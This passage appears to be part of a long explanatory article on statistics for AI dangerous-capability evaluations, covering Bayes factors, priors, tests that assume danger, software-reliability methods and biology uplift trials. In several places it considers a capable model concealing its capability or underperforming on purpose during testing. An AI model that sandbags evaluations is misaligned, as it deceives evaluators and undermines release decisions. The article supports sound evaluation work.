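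Automation can widen the gap between what a test measures and the capability of interest. The International Network warns that automated grading favours whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be that capability. A multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge is easy to run 100,000 times, but it can't show whether a novice would contaminate the cell culture.

### Adding bias to the calculation

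The effect on the original example depends on the kind of error. The table adds three errors to that example, one after another, and keeps the score of 25.342%, the flat prior from 25% to 100%, and the even prior odds.

| Errors included | p-value | Bayes factor for safe | Posterior for "exactly 25%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 100,000 independent answers | 0.006 | 9.7 | 0.91 |
| Also repeated questions, ρ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 58 | 0.98 |
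| Also a shared setup error of 1 point | 0.39 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Also a 10% chance that the test hides a capability | 0.39 | 8.1 | 0.89 |

The first two additions make the measurement less precise in both directions. An excess of 0.342 points is then unremarkable for a model that is guessing, so the p-value and the posterior for "safe" rise. The two methods no longer conflict, because both now favour "safe".

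The last addition works differently. It supposes that in one case in ten, the procedure would draw nothing out of a capable model, which would then score like a guesser. The p-value stays the same, since it assumes that the model has no capability to hide. The Bayes factor falls, because part of the alternative now predicts the score exactly as well as "safe" does. If the chance of hiding a capability is w, then

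Bayes factor for safe ≤ 1/w

With w = 10%, no result can favour "safe" by more than 10 to 1, and from even odds the posterior can't exceed 0.91.

If a tester ignores the possibility that a capable model might not show its capability on the test, the Bayes factor has no such limit. If the model had scored exactly 25% on 100,000 independent questions, a Bayes factor that accounts only for chance error would be about 437, giving a posterior of 0.998. With ten million questions, the Bayes factor would be about 4,370. Almost all of that apparent certainty comes from assuming that a capable model would have shown its capability.

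Positive controls could justify a smaller w, but the tester would need many of them. If the procedure finds the capability in ten out of ten independent reference models, w could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The tester would need about 300 reference models, with no misses, to show with the same confidence that w is below 1%.

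## Priors on capability and why they are disputed

To calculate the probability that a model is safe, a tester needs two priors. The first is the probability of "safe" before the test. The second describes how capable the model would be if it weren't safe. In the four-option example, the tester set the first at one half and spread the second evenly over success rates from 25% to 100%. The second is easier to overlook, and changing it can reverse the verdict.

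### A disagreement that more data does not settle

Suppose the tester keeps the score of 25,342 out of 100,000, but assumes that a model with some capability would have a success rate between 25% and 26%. A much larger share of the success rates allowed under the alternative now fits the score, so its average likelihood rises from 1.33 to 99. The Bayes factor for "safe" falls from 9.7 to 0.13, which means the same data now count against "safe" by nearly eight to one.

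The table gives the posterior for "exactly 25%" under four versions of the second prior and three of the first.

| Range of rates if the model has some capability | Bayes factor for safe | Posterior from 10% | Posterior from 50% | Posterior from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 26% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 25% to 35% | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 25% to 50% | 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
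| 25% to 100% | 9.7 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A reader who rejects the developer's starting probability can substitute another with a single multiplication, because the Bayes factor doesn't depend on it. But the Bayes factor does depend on the range of rates. Cousins remarks that textbooks often introduce the Bayes factor as the number by which data change prior odds, which gives the impression that it contains nothing subjective.

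In estimation, the prior usually matters less as data accumulate, and that is true here too. If the model has some capability, the tester with the narrow range and the tester with the wide one both estimate its rate at 25.34%, give or take 0.27 points. But their Bayes factors differ by a factor of 75, the ratio of the two widths, and would still do so after ten million questions. The statistician Robert Kass, whom Cousins quotes, says that Bayes factors are "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically".

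The data can still outweigh the constant. If the model's true rate were 25.342%, its score on a test of a million independent questions would be about eight standard errors above guessing. Even the tester with the wide range would get odds of about 50 billion to 1 against "exactly 25%". The width of the range affects the verdict only when the score is within a few standard errors of guessing.

The narrow range makes "exactly 25%" look worst, yet it is by far the most optimistic about danger, because it gives no probability to a rate above 26%. A tester who holds it ends up fairly sure that the model has some capability and completely sure that the capability is tiny.

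### Default widths

Jeffreys wanted a prior width that did not depend on anyone's choice, so he used the standard deviation of a single observation, reasoning that nothing else in the problem sets a scale. Later statisticians described this prior as containing as much information as one observation.

Datta and colleagues base the width of their heavy-tailed bell curve on the standard deviation of a single observation, which is 43 percentage points for one answer on the four-option test. For the score of 25,342, their formula gives a Bayes factor of about 17.5, or about 8.8 if the curve covers only rates above 25%.

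Cousins doubts that one observation's worth of information is a natural amount for a prior to contain, especially since it is often unclear what counts as one observation. In the last section's example of 500 questions asked 200 times each, the standard deviation is 43 points for a single answer but 14 points for a question's average over its 200 attempts. The Bayes factor changes threefold depending on which counts as an observation.

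The default width also depends on how many answer options each question has, although it is supposed to reflect the tester's beliefs about the model. On the four-option test, the default width of 43 points corresponds to knowing 58% of the answers. If the same questions had ten options each, the default width would correspond to knowing 33% of them.

### Priors that narrow as the test grows

When Bartlett corrected Lindley's formula, he also suggested making the prior width shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The measurement uncertainty shrinks at the same rate, so the two cancel and the Bayes factor no longer depends on the length of the test. David Cox defended the idea in 2006, arguing that people bother to test a sharp null only when the serious alternatives lie fairly close to it, so a prior that puts most of its probability far away is unrealistic.

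If a tester always spreads the alternative over ten standard errors above guessing, a score 2.5 standard errors above guessing gives a Bayes factor of 0.18 at any test length. But the tester then has to believe that the same model, if capable, could score up to 38.7% on a test with 1,000 questions, but only up to 26.4% on one with 100,000 and 25.14% on one with ten million.

Cox's argument is somewhat persuasive when researchers design an experiment around the effect they expect. Cousins finds that the link between design and expected effect is often weak in particle physics, where a general-purpose detector serves many searches. The link seems weaker still for an automated test whose length depends on the computing budget. The remedy is also a problem for safety tests, because a long enough test would rule out every dangerous level of capability before the model had answered a question.

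Christian Robert proposed in 1993 that the tester instead lower the prior probability of the null as the alternative gets wider, so that the posterior settles at a sensible value. Villa and Walker object in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) that this is incoherent in the limit, where the null has a prior probability of zero but a posterior probability above zero.

Robert's formula looks strange well before the limit, because it requires a tester who knows less about how capable the model might be to start out surer that it has some capability. With a bell-shaped prior 75 points wide, the tester on the four-option test would have to start with a probability of 0.07% that the model is guessing, and would finish at 1.7%.

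Villa and Walker would choose a finite width for the prior so that the Bayesian test rejects a true null as often as a significance test at a chosen level. This removes the conflict, but only by making the two tests identical. They accept this, and say that both methods reject the null beyond some cutoff and differ only in how the tester picks the cutoff.

### Lower bounds over many priors

Another approach is to look for a conclusion that holds for every reasonable prior width. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) calculated the lowest posterior probability a null could have across wide classes of priors, both for normally distributed data and for counts of successes and failures. These minimums were still much larger than the p-value.

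Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, reduced such bounds to a formula that needs only the p-value:

lowest Bayes factor for the null ≈ −e × p × ln(p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula closely approximates the exact bound for priors that are single-peaked and symmetric about the null. A p-value of 0.05 gives 0.41, so the odds against the null can't be much higher than 2.5 to 1, and if the prior odds are even, the null's posterior probability is at least 29%. The p-value of 0.006 on the four-option test gives about 0.09, so the odds against "exactly 25%" are at most about 12 to 1.

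Sellke and colleagues make the point without Bayesian language by imagining a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among the trials with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, at least 23% involve a useless drug, and typically close to half do. (The minimum is below 29% here because it allows for any pattern of effects among the drugs that work.) Among those with a p-value of 0.01, the minimum is 7% and the typical share is about 15%. These shares are so high because p-values near the observed value aren't very common even when a drug works. For example, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is at most 3.7 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't.

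This bound is a good warning for anyone who reads a rejection of "safe" at the 5% level as near-proof of a capability, but it is much less useful for certifying safety. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from the priors least favourable to the null, and they recommend a full analysis whenever the tester can specify an alternative. The bound also can't exceed 1, and the software function *bcal*, which implements the formula, returns exactly 1 for any p-value too large for it. The bound can therefore show that the evidence against "safe" is weak, but not that there is evidence for "safe".

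The bound also does not depend on sample size. The documentation for R-universe's statistics package *pcal* cites a warning by Pericchi and Torres that the bound may therefore be too conservative for large samples. On the four-option test, the bound stays at about 0.09 regardless of the number of questions, while the Bayes factor with the wide range rises from 1.0 at 1,000 questions to 97 at ten million.

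Testing a single value also becomes harder to justify with very large samples. Sellke and colleagues say a single value can stand in for a small range only if the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error on each side. At 100,000 questions that is 0.03 percentage points, so anyone who would call a model at 25.1% "guessing" should test a range instead.

### Publishing the whole range

A tester who can't defend one prior can publish the results for several. Hong and colleagues did something similar in their laboratory trial of uplift, fitting four statistical models and reporting all of them. All four gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect of access to language models, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

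The range of posteriors may be too wide to help. In the table above, it runs from 0.01 to 0.99. A sign-off committee could learn more from the point at which the verdict changes. For the score of 25,342, the Bayes factor is 1 when the alternative runs from 25% to about 33%. The committee can then discuss whether a model with some knowledge of the subject could plausibly score above 33%, and its members may have evidence on that.

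The width of the prior makes little difference to the below-threshold hypothesis, because every prior in the table leaves practically no chance that the true rate exceeds a danger level of 80%. But priors do matter when the score is near the threshold, when the test may have missed a capability, or when there are few data. All three happen in biology, where a committee's real question is about people in laboratories and the best studies have only a handful of successes.

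### Where a capability prior could come from

The obvious starting point for a prior is how earlier models performed. If the previous five models in a series scored no better than chance on a test, the sixth may well do the same. But developers train each model to be better than the last, so an old result is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the new model's capability. Old results also go out of date quickly. A co-author of the trial by Hong and colleagues notes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

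A prior based on the trend across models can account for this improvement. Suppose successive models scored 26%, 28%, 33% and 41% on the four-option test. A 50% prior probability that the next model is only guessing would then be too high, and the scatter of past scores around the trend suggests how wide the prior should be. The trend means little if testers used better prompts and tools each time. It can also hide a jump in the capability that matters. If a task has three independent steps and success on each rises from 50% to 80%, success on the whole task rises from 12.5% to 51%.

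Biology has many question-and-answer benchmarks, so there are plenty of results on related tasks. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Benchmark scores also tend to be highly correlated across fields, which is some reason to use scores in one field to estimate those in another. But they may not predict what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.

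The remaining source is forecasts, which can draw on all of this evidence but also on the forecasters' assumptions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the experts held doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Even when the experts are this well qualified, forecasts of rare epidemics are very hard to check.

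### What forecasters expected of a laboratory trial

A trial is much easier to check. Active Site, a research nonprofit, summarises in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* the trial that Hong and colleagues ran for it in summer 2025. Before anyone knew the results, the same forecasting institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without language models.

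Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.)

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
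| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated the novices, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' error was mainly about the novices rather than the models' effect. The ratios of the median forecasts imply that the virologists expected the models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists were arguably closer on the models' effect, which is what a prior on uplift describes.

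The groups were small, so none of these results is firm. The virologists' forecast for the group with language models differed from everyone else's with a p-value of 0.065. The three groups kept the same order in a little over three quarters of Parry and colleagues' resamples.

### What the trial found

The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, but with minimal instructions. Random assignment determined who could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and decided how to analyze the results before they learned the group assignments.

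The completion rate for the core workflow was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them. A one-sided test for a benefit gave P = 0.759, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval includes a reduction of three quarters and an increase of more than two and a half times, so this result is not evidence that the models gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power. At the rates they saw, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the group with the models would have put that group ahead.

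If we choose the best-fitting baseline for each hypothesis, "no uplift" fits the nine successes about 2.6 times as well as a doubling of the success rate, and about 39 times as well as a fivefold increase. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence against a moderate one, so a committee that thought a doubling quite likely before the trial should still think so.

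The Bayesian analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards estimates that the models raise success 1.4-fold on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. For the core workflow, the raw data gave a ratio of 0.79, an apparent disadvantage, but the analysis estimates 1.32 because it uses a prior based on the related tasks. That prior is reasonable here because the same people attempted all the tasks with the same tools. It also makes the 1.4-fold estimate depend on how similar the tasks really are.

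The other results are in the same direction. The group with the models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 69% of the group with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value for that task was 0.025. The researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, and this result would not be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for five tasks.

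The trial also can't show the most the models could do for more skilled users. Two in five participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. The models are also now well over a year old.

### How the forecasts changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Both times, Parry and colleagues asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the post's own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although its summary says that most lowered theirs slightly.

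A small change is about right for such a trial. The models had helped less than the forecasters expected, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and several steps separate completing the tasks from causing an epidemic. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with the models and 5% without, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

The forecasters differed from one another far more than they changed their own forecasts. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters' accuracy on the trial did little to settle the question. The 15 people who had predicted it best gave a median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% afterwards. The range narrowed a lot in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may be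 imitation.

Published forecasts can also mislead testers about how wide a prior should be. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the participants with models would succeed, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range measures how much the forecasters differ, not how uncertain each of them should be, so a tester who used it as the prior width would be far too confident. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, the observed success rate in a new trial with 77 people in that group would fall between 6% and 7.5% only about 18% of the time.

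### A large effect at the computer

Another 2026 study found the large uplift that many experts had expected in the laboratory, but on biology problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of these problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Some participants could consult several frontier models, and the others had the internet without those models.

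Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On a logarithmic scale, the odds ratio is almost six standard errors from "no uplift". No defensible prior width could make the evidence favour "no uplift", so the significance test and Bayes's theorem lead to the same conclusion.

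Novices with the models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the other set, both groups received the key scientific paper in advance, which probably left less for the models to add. Novices with the models also did better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

Ten of the study's participants alternated between working with and without the models on a fixed schedule rather than at random. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain an effect of this size.

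The two studies used several of the same models, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. At a computer, a novice can often submit what the model says, and four in five participants with access reported getting direct answers to key questions. Models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to an untrained person, and that their own trial may understate what a more practised user could do. Both could help explain the gap.

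A committee that had taken the computer-based result as its prior for the laboratory would have expected the odds of success to rise roughly fourfold, which fits the trial's data badly. A committee using such results should allow a wide margin for the change of setting. Zhang and colleagues leave open how their findings carry over to laboratory work.

### Who should set the prior

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a prior that favours safety. The obvious way to get one is to raise the starting probability of "safe", and critics will notice that. When the "safe" hypothesis is "exactly 25%", the developer can also raise the Bayes factor for safe by choosing a vague alternative. This is harder to spot, because a developer that claims to have no idea how capable its model might be sounds modest.

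Fixing both priors before the test prevents the developer from choosing a convenient width after seeing the score. The METR post calls predictions registered in advance "a very useful reference point" for interpreting the laboratory trial. But a developer can also choose a convenient width beforehand, so someone else should help choose it.

The laboratory trial suggests how that could work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, provided part of the funding. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it, and a separate institute supplied the forecasts. The METR post proposes that AI companies jointly fund more such trials, or that government AI safety institutes run them. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good biology benchmark.

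Outside forecasters don't remove the problem entirely, because whoever picks the panel strongly influences the prior. A panel of virologists would have expected 40% of novices with language models to succeed, and a panel of superforecasters 16%. A regulator could reduce that influence by using several groups, publishing the result under each group's prior, and giving more weight over time to the groups whose forecasts prove accurate.

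The panel should also forecast what it believes, and not shade its estimates towards danger on the grounds that releasing a dangerous model is the worse mistake. If the sign-off rule already allows for how serious each error is, shading the estimates would count the same caution twice, and readers of the posterior couldn't tell how much of it reflected evidence.

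## Making danger the hypothesis to be rejected

A developer can avoid arguments about priors by reversing the test. The tester assumes that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at a rate of at least p₀, and signs off only if the results reject that assumption. A false rejection then means releasing a dangerous model, so the significance level limits the probability of the error that a sign-off committee fears most.

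### Counting clean attempts

Suppose the danger level is a success rate of 1% and the model fails every attempt. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Of all the rates at or above 1%, exactly 1% makes a clean record most likely, so the p-value is 0.99ⁿ. To reject danger at the 5% level, the tester needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

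That means 299 clean attempts. For a danger level of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. The number is close to 3 divided by the danger level, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The test often does not certify models that are below the danger level but not far below it. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A tester who wants to allow one success must plan 473 attempts in advance. If the tester plans 299 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 473, a model with a success rate of 1% passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

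The 5% limit also isn't the probability that a model which passes is dangerous. If nine in ten of the models tested had a success rate of exactly 1% and the rest could never succeed, 31% of those that passed would be dangerous. Testing with the reversed null doesn't require a prior, but a committee needs one to estimate how likely a model that passes is to be dangerous.

### Stopping early, and testing many capabilities

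Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base their method on the reversed null. They derive exact tests for any number of attempts and successes, and a sequential test that checks the evidence as it comes in. When the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average for the same guarantees.

A sequential test of this kind needs a second success rate, low enough to be acceptable, such as 0.1%. The tester tracks how many times more probable the results are at 0.1% than at 1%. Each failed attempt multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The tester certifies the model if the ratio reaches 20 and holds it back if the ratio falls to one tenth. With these limits, the test certifies a model with a 1% success rate at most 5% of the time, and holds back a model with a 0.1% success rate at most 10% of the time.

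A model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts, 30% fewer than the 473 required by a fixed-length test with the same two guarantees. One success raises the number of unsuccessful attempts the model needs to pass by about 254. Simply requiring 299 attempts with no successes makes for a shorter test, but a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail it about a quarter of the time.

The abstract of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper doesn't name the published evaluations that they found underpowered. An evaluation with only ten attempts would be too small to certify that a model's success rate is below 1%, because even ten failures rule out only rates above 26%.

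The paper also covers corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Whether a developer needs one depends on the claim. If sign-off requires a pass on all 20 tests, no correction is necessary, because a model with one dangerous capability still has to pass the test for that capability, which it does at most 5% of the time. But this requirement makes it hard for harmless models to pass. If grading errors give a model an apparent success rate of 0.1% on each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 0.25% chance of a clean record on all of them.

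### When the posterior certifies and the test does not

A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior over success rates from 0 to 100% gives almost the same result as the reversed test. After n clean attempts, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. For 299 attempts, this is 0.951, which leaves a 0.049 probability of danger, close to the p-value of 0.0495 against danger. The uniform prior is severe because it gives a 99% probability, before any testing, that the model is above the danger level.

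Now suppose the tester gives a probability of one half to a success rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 50 clean attempts, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is about 0.99. The p-value against danger is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the test withholds certification even though the posterior probability supports it.

A model that can never succeed always produces 50 failures, while a model whose success rate is drawn from the even spread does so once in 51 times on average. The odds in favour of a rate of exactly zero are therefore 51 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Including rates between zero and 1% adds almost another percentage point.

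Both calculations are correct. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 50 times in a row 61% of the time, so the results hardly distinguish it from a model that can never succeed. The posterior is high for the same reason that the Bayes factor was 301 after 300 failures. The even spread puts most of its probability on much higher success rates, which a run of failures soon rules out.

More clean attempts close the gap here, unlike in the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, where more data at a fixed p-value widens it. After 299 clean attempts, the test certifies the model too. Whether 50 can be enough depends on whether the tester had good reason to put half the prior on zero.

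### What software engineers found

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this question for decades. Regulators often require civil aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing it would take to support a claim that a system meets such a requirement.

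They began with a prior that represents near-total ignorance of the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Without a strong prior, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. A strong prior shortens the test, but most of the conclusion then comes from the prior. To claim a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, an assessor must have more or less believed the claim before the test began.

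Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a first failure is about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years. AI developers can copy a model and run short automated tests far more cheaply than anyone can duplicate a flight computer, and their danger levels may be much less strict than one in a billion. But they can't speed up a laboratory trial this way.

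Some assessors instead considered the probability that the software contains no dangerous faults at all, which Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the probability of perfection. In one of their examples, a type of airliner makes 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. Even if its software fails only once in ten million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure in that lifetime. But if an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance of a failure is at most 10%, regardless of the number of flights.

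This is the same lump of prior probability at zero, and software researchers are strict about when an assessor may use it. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% is plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit, or when a formal proof excludes one kind of failure. They consider it negligible for most large products, such as word processors. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory that certification works by building confidence that software is free of faults.

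Nobody can prove that a frontier language model lacks a skill, as they might prove that a few lines of code have no faults. Its success rate is also unlikely to be exactly zero, because it chooses its words partly at random and even a very weak model might produce a working attack by chance. This second problem is less serious, because a rate of one in a billion behaves like zero in any feasible test. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) makes a similar allowance for software that is "quasi-fault-free". Assigning a large probability to a rate at or near zero seems reasonable for GPT-2, but it needs much stronger support for a model that already succeeds at related tasks.

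### The worst prior that fits what is agreed

Even if a committee agrees on the probability of zero, its members may disagree about the rest of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by requiring only the beliefs they can justify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early version for experts who could state their confidence in a claim about a failure rate but not a whole prior.

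*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the general definition. The assessor considers every prior that fits the agreed beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the lowest posterior probability for the claim.

Suppose the committee agrees only that there is a 50% probability of a success rate of exactly zero. For the claim "below 1%", the worst prior puts the other 50% just above 1%. A higher rate would be easier for clean attempts to rule out, and a lower one would make the claim true. After 50 clean attempts, the posterior is then

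0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰) = 0.62

With the even spread, the posterior was 0.99. Starting from even odds, the worst-case posterior is 1/(1 + p-value), so it reaches 0.95 after 293 clean attempts, almost as many as the reversed test requires.

The table shows how many clean attempts it takes to reach a 95% posterior for a rate below 1%.

| Prior probability of exactly zero | Rest spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Rest placed just above 1% |
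|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | never |
| 10% | 75 | 512 |
| 50% | 16 | 293 |
| 90% | 2 | 75 |

With the even spread, a committee that starts at 50% would certify a model after 16 failed attempts. A model with a success rate of 1% would pass that test 85% of the time. The worst-case column is a much safer guide, and good prior evidence still reduces the number of attempts needed. A committee that can justify starting at 90% needs only a quarter as many attempts as the reversed test.

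Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a prior that is pessimistic before testing can produce optimistic conclusions afterwards. In the extreme case, the tester assumes that a model with any dangerous capability would succeed on every attempt. A single failure would then convince the tester that the model has none.

The worst prior also changes with the question. Strigini and Povyakalo wanted to predict how likely software was to keep working, and an AI developer might ask how likely a model is to keep failing once attackers have it. Suppose the committee agrees on a 50% probability that the model's success rate is zero, and the model then fails 300 test attempts. By their method, the chance that the next 300 attempts also fail is at least 83%. For the next 30,000 attempts, which a widely used model could easily face, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 52%, barely above the committee's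 initial 50%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a uniform prior adds to confidence. Under that prior, 4,602 clean runs give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probability that the uniform prior places in each of three ranges of failure rates. The worst prior with the same three probabilities required between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs for the same confidence, depending on where the ranges began and ended. The extra confidence had come from the uniform prior's smooth shape within each range, which an assessor would rarely have evidence for.

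For some choices of the ranges in their method, no number of successes after a single failure is enough. Assessors may find this too conservative, but Salako and Muhammad reply that it shows how little the stated beliefs and the data can support.

### Rare capabilities and weak tests

The main objection to the reversed null is that it requires too many attempts. Ruling out a danger level of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, and some long tasks cost hundreds of dollars per attempt. Human trials are even more limited in size. If none of the 77 people with language models in the trial by Hong and colleagues had completed the core tasks, the result would have ruled out only success rates above 3.8%.

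Kaur checked the sizes of eight public evaluation suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to reject a harmful-output rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to reject a rate of 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would produce none on a 520-prompt suite 59% of the time. These suites don't all measure dangerous capabilities, so the comparison shows only whether tests of this size could support a claim that a model lacks one.

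Research on driverless cars has met the same limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that demonstrating very low accident rates through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to include what engineers know before testing, which helps a great deal if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. But a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), observes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining that assurance. The developers who most need strong prior evidence therefore have particular difficulty getting it.

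The second objection is that clean attempts mean little if the elicitation was weak. If attackers' tools make them ten times as likely to succeed as the testers, 299 clean attempts rule out only a success rate of 10% or more for the attackers. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe a similar concept in software engineering called "testability", the probability that a program will fail under test if it contains a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that assessors usually can't demonstrate a minimum value for testability.

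A better procedure can provide far more evidence than a longer test. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign shifts the odds by 9 to 1 towards "acceptable". A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to produce the same shift if the harm rate per prompt were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign instead found harm in 85% of acceptable models, five clean campaigns together would provide less evidence than one did in the first case. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own.

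*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally can't yet rule out a harmful capability. That is a fair description of tests used alone, unless the model is very weak or the threshold for danger is set high.

### Arguing inability from several kinds of evidence

The British government's AI Security Institute offers a way to combine tests with other evidence. Its inability argument is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries commonly use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the inability argument to hacking. It sets out a main claim, narrower claims beneath it, and the evidence for each.

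The developer splits the main claim into cases, each with a particular attacker, method and target. In one case, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The evidence includes the test results, expert opinion or experiments that justify the choice of practice tasks, and reasons to believe the model didn't underperform on purpose.

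Testing each step of an attack separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to reject danger. Suppose an attack has three steps and the model fails ten times at each. Among models that complete the whole attack at least 0.1% of the time, the one most likely to produce this record succeeds at each step 10% of the time. Its probability of failing all 30 attempts is 0.9³⁰, or 0.042, so the tester can reject danger at the 5% level. Testing only the whole attack would take 2,995 attempts.

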